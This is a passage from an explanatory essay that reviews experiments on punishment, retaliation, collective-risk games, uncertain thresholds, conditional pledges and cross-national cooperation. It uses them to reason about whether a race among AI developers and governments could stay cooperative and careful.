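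This is good evidence against strict self-interest, but the motive need not be kind. Someone who only wanted others to have more money would not pay to take it away from them. A dislike of being behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's theory, fits better. In the example above, the free rider is 20 tokens ahead of each contributor. A contributor who spends 1 token on punishment cuts that lead to 16.6. If contributors compare themselves only with the free rider, spending the token is worthwhile when α, their dislike of being behind, is above about 0.3.

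Anger probably also plays a part. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people to imagine that they had contributed 16 francs to a project, that the next two members had contributed 14 and 18, and that the last member had contributed only 2. On average, these people rated their anger at the last member 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell to 3.8 when the first three contributions were 5, 3 and 7 francs.

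Raihani and Bshary suggest that people punish to get ahead of others. In most of these experiments, a fine takes more from its target than it costs the punisher, so it improves the punisher's position relative to the target whether or not the target starts cooperating. They cite a one-off public goods game in which free riders punished as much as cooperators did. In an AI race, a developer with this motive might want to punish a rival for being ahead, even if the rival was careful.

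Laboratory games may also exaggerate how willing people are to punish, because they offer few alternatives. Raihani and Bshary point out that outside the laboratory, people often stop helping cheats, or leave, rather than give something up to harm them.

### When punishment leaves a group poorer

Most experimenters change one feature of the game at a time, which makes it hard to tell which features matter most or how they combine. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 at once. They recruited 7,100 people online for 360 versions of the game, in groups of 2 to 20 and for 1 to 30 rounds. They varied whether players could chat, reward each other and see each other's earnings, as well as how much a fine cost the player who imposed it and how much it took from the player who was fined. Each version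 with punishment had an otherwise identical counterpart without it.

Alsobay and colleagues ran 320 versions of the game once each to look for patterns, then tested those patterns on 40 new versions (20 pairs), with about ten groups playing each. In the first 320, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered normalized efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63.

Normalized efficiency measures how much of the possible gain from cooperation a group keeps after paying for fines:

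(group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

In the usual four-player game, the group earns 80 tokens if nobody contributes and 128 if everyone contributes everything, a maximum gain of 48. Suppose each player contributes 12 tokens and nobody punishes. The group then earns 108.8, and its normalized efficiency is 28.8/48, or 0.6. Now suppose punishment raises each contribution to 16, but the players together spend 4 tokens on fines that take away another 12. The group's earnings fall to 102.4 and its normalized efficiency to 0.47, even though everyone contributes more. A group that contributed nothing but still punished would have a normalized efficiency below 0.

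In the second set, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though the drop in efficiency narrowly missed statistical significance. Punishment's effect on efficiency varied widely among the 20 pairs, from a 44% loss (0.72 to 0.40) to a 29% gain (0.63 to 0.81). The true range is probably narrower, since Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only about 37% of the variation between pairs reflects real differences and the rest is due to chance.

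Some of the variation was predictable, though. Alsobay and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the first set of games, and its predictions accounted for 53% of the variation in how well groups with punishment did in the second set. They also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions. The academics' average forecast and the public's were both barely better than guessing the same figure every time, and no individual forecaster beat the model. People who feel sure that punishment would help or harm in a new setting are probably overconfident.

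To find out which features the model relied on, the researchers shuffled them one at a time. Shuffling communication, so that the model treated some groups that could chat as if they couldn't and vice versa, increased its errors by 60%. The next largest increase, 18%, came from shuffling whether players' money started in their own accounts or in the shared fund. Shuffling the number of rounds increased errors by 11.5%. Shuffling how much a fine took away relative to its cost, a common subject of earlier research, made almost no difference.

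Punishment was consistently more effective when players could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk can agree on what everyone should contribute, so that fewer fines seem arbitrary or provoke revenge. They suggest that players can also divide up the punishing, instead of all fining one free rider and ignoring another. The experiment didn't test these explanations, but in one game 15 players did use the chat to coordinate, agreeing to spend all their coins on rewarding each other. They earned so much more than they would have by contributing fully that the researchers left the game out of the analysis.

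Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could communicate. This is hard to reconcile with Fehr and Gächter's results, because their students couldn't talk and still gained from punishment in the later rounds. One likely reason is that Fehr and Gächter's lasting groups contributed only 37% of their tokens without punishment, while Alsobay and colleagues' groups contributed 73%. When people already cooperate, fines can't raise contributions as much, but they cost the same.

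### Retaliation

Fehr and Gächter's students never learned who had fined them, so they couldn't retaliate against that person. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) added a third stage to the same game, in which players saw who had fined them and could pay to fine those players in return.

Among 36 students who changed groups every round, average contributions were 3.59 tokens without punishment and 3.77 with punishment and retaliation. In a comparison session where nobody could retaliate, punishment raised contributions from 6.9 to 10.4. Students retaliated against a quarter of the 136 fines, and more than half of those who retaliated returned exactly as many points as they had received.

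The fear of retaliation may do more harm than retaliation. The 36 students had 1,080 opportunities to punish and used only about one in eight. The published version of the study (Nikiforakis, 2008) reports that cooperators were less willing to punish free riders who could retaliate, and that groups where retaliation was possible ended up with less money than groups with no punishment.

People may also wait until it is safe to take revenge. In an experiment reported in *I Dare You to Punish Me* (2012), 96 people had five rounds of punishment after each series of public goods games. In the second and third series, punishment rose in the final round, when no one could retaliate. In each case, the rise came from ten people who spent heavily on punishment. Some were avenging a fine from the round before, and others had waited longer.

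Punishment doesn't necessarily raise earnings, even over many rounds. Engelmann and Nikiforakis had groups play for 30 rounds. Punishment raised earnings when players couldn't avenge it, but not when they could punish almost freely, including in revenge.

Communication also helped in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, where players could recognise each other from one round to the next. They contributed more and earned more when they could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate against those who punished them.

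### Mistakes and unpredictable fines

Punishers may also misjudge what someone did. Suppose a selfish player in Fehr and Gächter's game is fined a fixed amount for appearing to contribute nothing. Contributing all 20 tokens costs this player 12, so a fine above 12 deters free riding if everyone sees contributions correctly. If observers are wrong 20% of the time, a contributor has a 20% chance of being fined and a free rider has an 80% chance. The fine then has to be above 20 tokens to deter free riding, and a fine that large takes about 4 tokens a round, on average, from players who always contribute.

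Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, studied a related problem, where players see contributions correctly but can't control the size of a fine. They recruited 320 people from 41 countries to play online in groups of four that changed every round. Each player received 10 units a round, and the experimenters doubled all contributions and shared them equally among the group. In the control condition, every unit a player spent on punishment took 3 units from the target. In the noisiest condition, it took a random amount between 0 and 6, averaging 3.

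Average earnings fell from 10.1 units a round in the control condition to 5.6 in the noisiest. Players would have earned 10 if nobody had contributed or punished, so punishment gave the control groups almost no net gain, and the noisiest groups would have earned much more by doing neither.

Unpredictable fines led to more punishment. The chance that a player would punish somebody in a given round rose from 35% to 53%. Spending on antisocial punishment, which falls on people who contributed as much as the punisher or more, rose from 0.42 to 0.93 units. Many players also stopped contributing everything and settled on about half. Rates of antisocial punishment vary a good deal between countries.

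Salahshour and colleagues think that a fine loses its meaning when its size is partly accidental, and that people who feel unfairly treated respond with spite. Their experiment can't confirm this, but they cite a separate one that suggested the same, in which players had inaccurate information about each other's contributions. Such errors seem more likely in an AI race, because outsiders often can't see how much safety work a developer has done.

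### Punishers who profit

*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) examines what happens when people earn money by punishing. In the game, one person receives $20 and either keeps it all or splits it equally with a second person. An uninvolved third person can then take $5 or $10 from the first.

In the first experiment, 950 people decided whether to share. About 58% shared when there was no punisher and 59% when there was an unpaid one, but 49% did when they knew the punisher would get a bonus for punishing.

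In a second experiment, with 668 people and repeated rounds, paid punishers fined people 72% of the time when they kept everything and 23% of the time when they shared. Unpaid punishers fined them 51% and 8% of the time. At these rates, a $10 fine leaves someone who keeps everything $5.10 better off on average than someone who shares if the punisher is paid, and $5.70 better off if not. People who shared therefore gave up slightly less with a paid punisher, yet people shared less, starting in the first round with a paid punisher, before anyone had fined them.

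Alam and Rai argue that paying punishers changes how people interpret a fine. If the punisher might only want the bonus, a fine no longer shows that keeping the money was wrong, and sharing no longer seems safe. In another experiment, 72% of people who imagined a paid punisher thought the point of the game was to make as much money as possible, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one.

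Fair punishment only partly offset the harm from paying punishers. Alam and Rai programmed a punisher that always fined people for keeping the money and never for sharing it. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but people who believed the punisher was paid still shared less than the others. Changing the rules so that punishers could fine only people who had kept everything worked better, and payment no longer reduced sharing as much.

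People did not foresee this. Alam and Rai asked 399 people in the second person's position to choose the kind of punisher that would earn them the most. The largest share, 42.5%, chose a paid one. Those who chose a paid punisher with the larger fine could expect $4.73, almost 20% less than the $5.84 they would have received with no punisher.

### Leaving punishment to an institution

When players punish each other, they face a second free-rider problem. Everyone gains if somebody deters the free riders, but only the punisher gives something up to do it. A player who contributes to the project but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider.

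Larger groups have a greater need to deter free riders. In pilot runs for *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025), groups of five contributed a lot and rarely punished, because most had no free riders. Groups of ten nearly always had some. The researchers then made the fine each person could impose too small to deter anyone on its own, so that members had to coordinate their punishment.

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let players choose, in every round, between a group whose members could punish each other and a group whose members couldn't. Most avoided the group with punishment at first. Over time, nearly everyone moved to it, and contributions there were high, while cooperation in the other group collapsed. These players could learn from many rounds, which may be why they chose better than Alam and Rai's participants, who chose only once.

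In the group that Gürerk and colleagues called a sanctioning institution, members did the punishing themselves. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012) compared this with a shared fund that fined free riders automatically. Players could only support punishment for a kind of behaviour, not for a particular person, which leaves less room for revenge. In some games, players who contributed but didn't pay for punishment had to pay the same fine as free riders. Under that rule, most players chose the fund, even though they had to pay for it when there was nobody to punish.

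A fund of this kind needs much less goodwill than punishment between players does. If a fund in Fehr and Gächter's game reliably took more than 0.6 tokens (the net cost of contributing one) for every token a player kept, contributing everything would be the most profitable choice for everyone, however selfish. Selfish players would vote to set it up if it cost each of them less than the 12 tokens a round they would gain from full cooperation. But the vote would have to bind everyone, because a selfish player would rather let the others pay for the fund.

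An institution can also keep rivals from using punishment to get ahead of each other, and Raihani and Bshary think this would make it better at restoring cooperation. But a group then has to make sure the institution itself behaves properly. Alam and Rai describe this as another cooperation problem, and competing governments would have to solve it without a higher authority.

The institution must also enforce the right rule. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a version of the game where contributing was inefficient for the group, and punishment still helped to enforce contributions. Similarly, developers who all believed they had a duty to move fast could punish one that slowed down.

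## Do a shared danger and mutual promises make groups hold back?

Players who contribute nothing to an ordinary public goods game still keep the money they started with, but developers who neglect safety might lose what they already have. Climate researchers study this kind of danger with games in which a group that contributes too little can lose everything its members kept.

### A target to reach together

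Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that reused their design, describes the rules. Six players receive €40 each and have ten rounds to collect €120 in a common fund. In every round, each player contributes €0, €2 or €4. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they haven't contributed. If it falls short, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money too, and they know from the start which chance applies.

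At a 90% risk, five of ten groups in Milinski and colleagues' experiment reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

Some of these failures made good sense. An equal share of the target is €20, so a player who pays it in a successful group keeps €20 for certain. If one player pays nothing while the other five pay their shares, the group misses the target and that player gambles with the full €40.

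| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Player pays €20 and the group succeeds | Player pays nothing and the group fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 on average |
| 50% | €20 | €20 on average |
| 10% | €20 | €36 on average |

At a 10% risk, a group that ignores the target ends up richer on average than one that reaches it, so even altruists might ignore it. At 50%, both groups end up with the same amount on average. The 90% risk is the only one at which a selfish player clearly does better by paying a fair share when the others pay theirs. If the others pay nothing, one player's €40 can't reach €120, so paying nothing is best. The game at 90% is therefore a stag hunt, and some writers think the AI race is one too.

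Half the groups still failed at 90%, although they didn't need much trust to succeed. If each player had to choose once between paying €20 and paying nothing, paying would be the better bet for a player who thought there was more than an 11% chance that all five others would pay. For that, each of the others only needs to be about 64% likely to pay.

However, the real game gave players a reason to wait. If the fund is €4 short in the last round, a player with €24 left should pay the €4, because keeping €20 is much better than a 10% chance of keeping €24. But every player would rather somebody else paid. Groups often failed because they coordinated badly in the final rounds.

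### An uncertain threshold

The players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much the group had to contribute. The economist Scott Barrett argued in a 2013 paper on climate treaties that when countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies, and the stakes are high enough, they only have to coordinate, because "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe."

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had already tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Fear of a known threshold made groups almost certain to act together, even if they were unsure how much damage crossing it would do. But cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

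In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty it takes to change whether groups cooperate. They had 500 German students play in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. For the others, a computerised wheel picked it after they had bought their chips, from a range centred on 150 with every value equally likely.

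A €1 chip returns €0.05 to its buyer, so its net cost is €0.95. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone buys 15 chips, five of them at €1. A player who skips those five saves €4.75 but causes a catastrophe that costs that player €15, so skipping them loses money.

The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160. Suppose everyone buys 16 chips to be safe. A player who skips the six expensive ones saves €5.70, but the group's total falls to 154, which creates a 30% chance of catastrophe and costs the player €4.50 on average. Cutting back therefore earns the player an average of €1.20. But if all ten players do it, the group buys only 100 chips, the catastrophe is certain, and each player ends up €12 worse off than if nobody had cut back.

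In general, if the possible thresholds cover a range of *R* chips, each missing chip raises the risk by 1/*R* and costs the player who left it out €15/*R* on average. Full cooperation is an equilibrium only if this is at least the €0.95 that the player saves:

15/*R* ≥ 0.95, or *R* ≤ 15.8.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150, but the catastrophe is equally likely to cost each player €5 or €25. A player who skips five chips still saves €4.75 and causes the catastrophe for certain, losing €15 on average. That is the same choice as before, and a player who dislikes risk has even more reason to contribute. When the threshold is uncertain, one player's chips lower the odds of catastrophe a little, and nine-tenths of that benefit goes to other people.

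The students behaved much as the formula predicts. Before buying chips, they had each pledged an amount, which nothing obliged them to honour.

| Possible thresholds | Average cost to a player of one missing chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
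| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

All five versions drew on the same student population, so differences in character can't explain why 98% kept their word in one and 18% in another. The students also weren't strictly selfish. In the three versions where theory predicts that selfish players will buy no chips, they bought many, though mostly cheap ones. With the widest range, only 2 of the 100 students bought all 20 chips.

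Very little generosity was needed to save the groups with a range of 140 to 160. While a group's total is inside that range, one more €1 chip costs its buyer only €0.20 on average, after counting the lower risk, and brings the other nine players €7.20 between them. Someone who valued each euro of theirs at just three cents would buy it. But if the total will fall short of 140 anyway, the chip doesn't lower the risk and brings the others only €0.45, so even a fairly kind student who doubted the rest of the group might keep the euro. All ten groups failed, but we can't tell from this how many students were selfish and how many were distrustful.

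### What more information can do

Later experiments support the main result. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), groups played over several rounds, and partway through, some received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range where the threshold could lie. A warning that placed the threshold to within 10% raised contributions to about the level of groups that had known it from the start. Catastrophes also became rarer, though the evidence for this was weaker. A warning accurate only to within 30% had little effect.

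In all these games, players know the range of possible thresholds and the odds of each. With AI, nobody knows how much safety work would be enough, or how likely any given amount is to be enough. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) reports that in some experiments groups did better when they knew the probabilities of the possible thresholds, while in others there was no significant difference.

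Players might also pay to learn where the threshold is. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) uses a mathematical model and finds that this costly information sometimes helps a group and sometimes harms it. If players share what they learn within their group, groups start to succeed at lower levels of risk. Imprecise information does little harm when shared, but false information harms groups, especially when it starts with the best-connected players.

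Knowing the exact threshold would have helped Barrett and Dannenberg's students, even if it had been 200, the highest possible value. Each student would then have had to buy all 20 chips, but refusing would have saved them at most €10, and the catastrophe cost €15. The students failed because the threshold was uncertain, and a high threshold would have made little difference if they had known it.

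When nobody knows the threshold, a shared danger can't be relied on to keep selfish players cooperating, even if they all fear it. Each player's precautions reduce the risk only slightly, and they mostly protect others. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries in this position need some way to enforce cooperation, and they point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

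But the stakes matter too. If the catastrophe had cost each student €150 instead of €15, full cooperation would have been an equilibrium for any range up to 158 chips wide, including 100 to 200. A developer who thinks carelessness could kill everyone, itself included, may likewise have a selfish reason to be careful despite enormous uncertainty. The size of the catastrophe matters in this game because each player's own choice affects the risk, whereas in Tan's model it makes no difference because the other player deploys anyway. However, caution costs an AI company far more than it costs a student, and the size of the loss matters only relative to that expense.

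### Talk and pledges

People cooperate much more when they can talk. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results from experiments where self-interest conflicted with the group's interest. Communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person who could talk would cooperate more than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups.

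Talk could raise cooperation by making people like each other, letting them exchange promises, or helping them judge whom to trust. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) tried to separate these effects. Face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attribute roughly 74% of the increase to players working out how cooperative their partner was and acting on it.

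That would explain why talk has little effect on people who don't want to cooperate. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players of a collective-risk game could tell each other how they felt and how they thought the game was going. Free riders ignored these messages. Players who were inclined to cooperate coped better when their group had fallen behind on its contributions, and didn't give up as the deadline approached.

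Pledges worked well in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment only when players already had good reason to keep them. According to a questionnaire afterwards, students who knew the threshold, or nearly knew it, mostly used their pledges to signal what they meant to do. Students who faced a wider range of possible thresholds mostly used them to get others to contribute. A player who suspected this would have been right to discount the others' pledges.

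These promises were anonymous numbers on a screen, which may be partly why they had so little effect. Balliet's figures suggest that talking face to face would have had more. Still, a company that hears a rival promise to slow down should ask whether the rival would gain by breaking the promise.

### "I will if you will"

A player can also make a promise that takes effect only if others do their part. The conditional pauses proposed for AI rely on the same idea.

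In one simple version, everyone gives the lowest amount that anyone offers. In the usual public goods game, four players have 20 tokens each, and every contributed token pays 0.4 to each player. Suppose they offer 20, 15, 12 and 5. If each gave what they had offered, the player who gave 5 would earn 35.8 and the player who gave 20 would earn 20.8. Under the lowest-offer rule, all four give 5.

| Offers | Everyone gives | Each player earns |
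|---|---|---|
| 20, 15, 12, 5 | 5 | 23 |
| 20, 15, 12, 12 | 12 | 27.2 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 32 |

The player who offered 5 now loses by offering so little. Raising that offer by one token makes all four players give one more, so each of them pays 1 and gets back 1.6. The player who offered 20 took no risk, because nobody gives more than the lowest offer. So a purely selfish player can't do better than to offer everything.

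Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested this rule in groups of four who differed in wealth and in how much they gained from the project. They compared it with two others. In one, as in the Paris climate agreement, each player made a separate promise. In the other, as negotiators attempted for the Kyoto Protocol, players tried to agree unanimously on a different amount for each of them. Taking part was voluntary. The figures are averages for all players, as percentages of what would have been best for the group:

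| | Promised, if binding | Contributed, if binding | Promised, if not binding | Contributed, if not binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each promises separately | 40% | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| All agree on an amount for each | 33% | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| Lowest offer applies to all | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% |

When people made separate promises that they could break, they promised more but gave less. The lowest-offer rule did better than the others even without enforcement. Without enforcement, selfish players would have given nothing, so the 52% must come from other motives, such as a dislike of breaking promises or a wish to match what others give. But enforcement added 31 percentage points under this rule and only 11 to 14 under the others, so a good rule and enforcement work best together.

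Only 43% of negotiations over a different amount for each player ended in agreement, because every player wanted the others to contribute more. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four players identical, an equal split was the obvious answer, and negotiating individual amounts led to contributions of 58%, about the same as the 57% under the lowest-offer rule. A single number for everyone therefore helps most when the parties differ, as AI companies and governments do, provided they can find a number that means the same thing to all of them.

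The rule has two weaknesses. First, a selfish player would rather stay out of the agreement and benefit from it, as long as enough others stay in. In the experiment with binding promises, 82% joined anyway. Second, a single reluctant member lowers what everyone commits to. Schmidt and Ockenfels note that with 192 countries, some will always refuse an ambitious policy. They suggest starting with a club of the main players and bringing in the rest later with penalties and rewards.

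A different kind of conditional promise lets willing players contribute without the unwilling ones. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reports an experiment in which groups of five played 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 10 points and could contribute all or none of them. Each contribution gave every player in the group 6 points. In some groups, players simply chose whether to contribute. In others, each player named a condition, such as "only if at least three others contribute." A computer then found the largest set of players whose conditions could all be met together, and those players contributed.

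If all five demand that the other four contribute, everyone contributes and earns 30 points. A player who backs out voids the other four promises and ends up with 10, so cooperation is in each player's own interest. The demand is safe to make, because anyone who makes it either earns 30 or keeps their 10 points. If one player refuses, the others can lower their demand to three other contributors. They then earn 24 each while the refuser earns 34, which is unfair but still much better for them than 10.

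Over the last ten rounds, players who could set conditions contributed 93% of the time, compared with 60% for those who couldn't. In a harder version, each player had a 20% chance of being someone who gained nothing from the project, and players knew only their own status. Those who did gain contributed 81% of the time when they could set conditions and 53% when they couldn't. But in this version cooperation collapsed at the very end, when some players withdrew and so voided other players' promises that depended on them.

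*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2019) extended the idea to contributions of any size. Players could say how much they would give if the group's total reached a certain level. When players knew each other's payoffs, in almost 80% of outcomes nobody could have gained without somebody else losing. When they didn't, contributions were still fairly high and did not fall over time.

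All of these conditional promises can work without a known threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, from 100 to 200, a player who buys one more €1 chip alone gets back about €0.20. If all ten players had to contribute the lowest amount any of them offered, raising that offer by one chip would add ten chips to the total, cut the risk by ten percentage points and bring each player €2, so a selfish player would want to raise it. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment reported in *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game* (Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer, 2014), groups facing an uncertain threshold contributed significantly more when a unanimous vote bound every member than when each member decided alone.

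## How much do cooperation and punishment differ between countries?

Researchers disagree about how much people's willingness to cooperate varies between countries, but the evidence on punishment is clearer. In some places people mainly fine free riders, while in others they also fine the most generous members of the group, which reduces cooperation.

### Fines for the generous

Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the usual public goods game. Groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each token that a player spent on punishment took 3 from the target, and nobody learned who had fined them. These were the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities:

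| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

When punishment was possible, students in Athens contributed 29% of their tokens and students in Boston 90%. That gap of 12.3 tokens is nearly twice the largest gap without punishment, 6.6 tokens. The order of the cities also changed. Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston, so greater selfishness is unlikely to explain why the Muscat students contributed so much less when punishment was possible. Students in Melbourne contributed the least without punishment and almost tripled their contributions with it.

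Antisocial punishment, which means fining people who contributed at least as much as you did, explains much of the gap. Students in every city fined people who had contributed less than they had, and the amounts didn't differ much between cities. But in some cities they fined those who had contributed as much or more just as heavily. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (the rank correlation was −0.90, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Boston had the least antisocial punishment and Chengdu the fifth least, so the American and Chinese students were both in the half of the cities where it was less common.

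Fining contributors weakens the reason to contribute. Free riding saves a player 12 tokens, so contributing is worthwhile only if it reduces the player's fines by more than 12. It is worthwhile if free riders are fined 15 tokens and contributors nothing. But if contributors are fined 6, contributing reduces fines by only 9 tokens, so free riding is more profitable even with the 15-token fine.

Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. Students who were fined in one round tended to spend more on it in the next, and the pattern was strong in seven cities. They couldn't know who had fined them, but could guess it was the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some students wanted to come out ahead of others, or resented people whose generosity made them look bad.

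Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries with a weak rule of law and where people more readily excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) points out that these are only correlations. Low cooperation might also have come before the antisocial punishment, since students in cities with a lot of it already contributed less in the opening round, before anyone had paid a fine, though they may have expected the fines. Antisocial punishment also doesn't depend only on where people come from, because Salahshour and colleagues increased it just by making the size of fines unpredictable.

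Still, Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010) found that cultural background had a substantial effect on cooperation, even after accounting for differences between individuals and between groups. This was particularly true when players could punish.

### Compatriots and foreigners

All of these students played with people from their own city. Cooperation between countries also depends on how people treat foreigners. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) studied this with an online prisoner's dilemma. The 18,411 participants each made 12 decisions, always with a new partner. They had 10 units and could give any number to the partner, who would receive double. The partner was a compatriot, someone from one of 16 other nations, or a person of unknown nationality.

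National parochialism is the tendency to cooperate more with people of one's own nation than with foreigners or strangers. Romano and colleagues found it in all 42 nations they studied, and it was statistically significant in 39. On average, people cooperated 0.22 standard deviations more with compatriots. They favoured compatriots just as much when their choices stayed private, so they weren't simply protecting their reputations.

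Parochialism barely varied between nations. Its standard deviation was 0.13 between nations and 1.25 within them, so differences between nations made up only about 1% of the total variation. Romano and colleagues found no link between parochialism and the rule of law, government effectiveness or religion.

The American and Chinese figures were further apart on cooperation than on parochialism:

| | Participants | Average share given | Parochialism, in standard deviations |
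|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 378 | 48% | 0.23 |
| China | 393 | 36% | 0.38 |
| Canada | 379 | 45% | 0.40 |
| Hong Kong | 390 | 38% | 0.06 |

Americans gave more than people in any other nation except Bolivia, and only the Japanese and Indonesians gave less than the Chinese. But Canadians were slightly more parochial than the Chinese, and people in Hong Kong were hardly parochial at all, so it would be rash to attribute China's figure to its culture or form of government. With fewer than 400 people per country, chance could also account for much of the difference between 0.23 and 0.38.

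Most of these choices were hypothetical. Romano and colleagues paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland and found that payment made no significant difference there, but nobody in the United States or China played for money. China was also not among the 16 partner nations, so no American knowingly decided how much to give a Chinese partner. We therefore can't learn from this experiment how Americans treat the country their government sees as its main rival.

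Parochialism is also milder than what modellers of the AI race call enmity, a team's loss when a rival succeeds instead. Romano and colleagues found that people were favouring their compatriots rather than trying to harm foreigners. People also expected compatriots to give more, so trust may explain some of the difference. However, Romano and colleagues note that the prisoner's dilemma may not be ideal for studying a wish to harm outsiders.

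Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, did use real money, about a dollar per decision. They asked people in the United States, China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia how far they identified with all humanity and how open they were to other cultures. They then sorted them into groups with low, medium and high "global consciousness". In a prisoner's dilemma with 4,925 people, these groups gave away the following shares of their money:

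| Global consciousness | To a compatriot | To a foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 51% | 45% |
| Medium | 53% | 48% |
| High | 59% | 56% |

People with a more global outlook gave more to both partners, with a smaller gap between the two amounts. The gap narrowed about as much in China as in the United States. These effects were small, and outlook accounted for less than 3% of the variation in what people gave to foreigners. People with a highly global outlook also earned the least.

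In another game, 12 people from the six places each divided 10 points between themselves, a regional account and a world account shared by the whole group. The experimenters doubled the points in the regional account and tripled those in the world account. Even people with low global consciousness put slightly more into the world account (30%) than into the regional one (28%), so a mild preference for compatriots needn't prevent cooperation when there is more to gain from working with everyone. In the United States, people with low global consciousness gave less to the world account than other people did, but in China global consciousness made no significant difference. Fewer than a third of the original participants returned for this game, which makes the comparison between the two countries less reliable.

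### Why national averages differ

*Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022) combined 1,506 studies from 70 societies and found very little difference in how much strangers cooperated. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 50,000 people in 125 countries the same choice and found large differences. Americans could take $100, or take $70 and trigger a $400 donation to a climate charity if another randomly chosen American also took the $70. People elsewhere chose between equivalent sums. Worldwide, 69% chose the smaller amount, but national figures ranged from 28% in Egypt to more than 90% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan.

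Andre and colleagues think the earlier analysis may have missed differences between countries because it pooled experiments with different rules, most of them on students. This is plausible, especially because their national figures correlate with those of Romano and colleagues, who also used the same game in every country. But people's choices about a climate charity also depend on how much they worry about the climate, which may exaggerate the differences in cooperation.

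Two countries with equally generous people could have very different rates of cooperation if people in one trust each other more. An American who cooperates in this game gives up $30 for a chance of a $400 donation. Someone who is 69% sure that the other person will cooperate can expect to add $276 to the charity's funds, and should cooperate if a donated dollar is worth at least 11 cents to them. Someone who is only 28% sure should cooperate only if it is worth at least 27 cents. Andre and colleagues found that people in countries with more cooperation also expected more of it.

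*The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* (2021) compares cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with the values different societies emphasize. Societies that cooperated more had stricter norms against failing to cooperate, but they didn't place more value on unselfishness. The paper suggests lack of trust as one possible explanation.

Cooperative societies aren't necessarily less competitive either. In *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies*, Jin, Romano and colleagues (2025) had 3,371 people play two games with compatriots. In the first, they could spend money to try to take whatever the other player hadn't spent. In the second, both players earned a bonus if their combined contributions reached a target, so even a selfish player had reason to contribute if the other did. People competed and cooperated more in societies where they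 thought others cared strongly about honour, meaning a reputation for toughness and their family's good name. Egyptians, who scored highest on honour, put 69% of their money into competing and 67% into cooperating, compared with 62% and 61% for Americans, who scored lowest.

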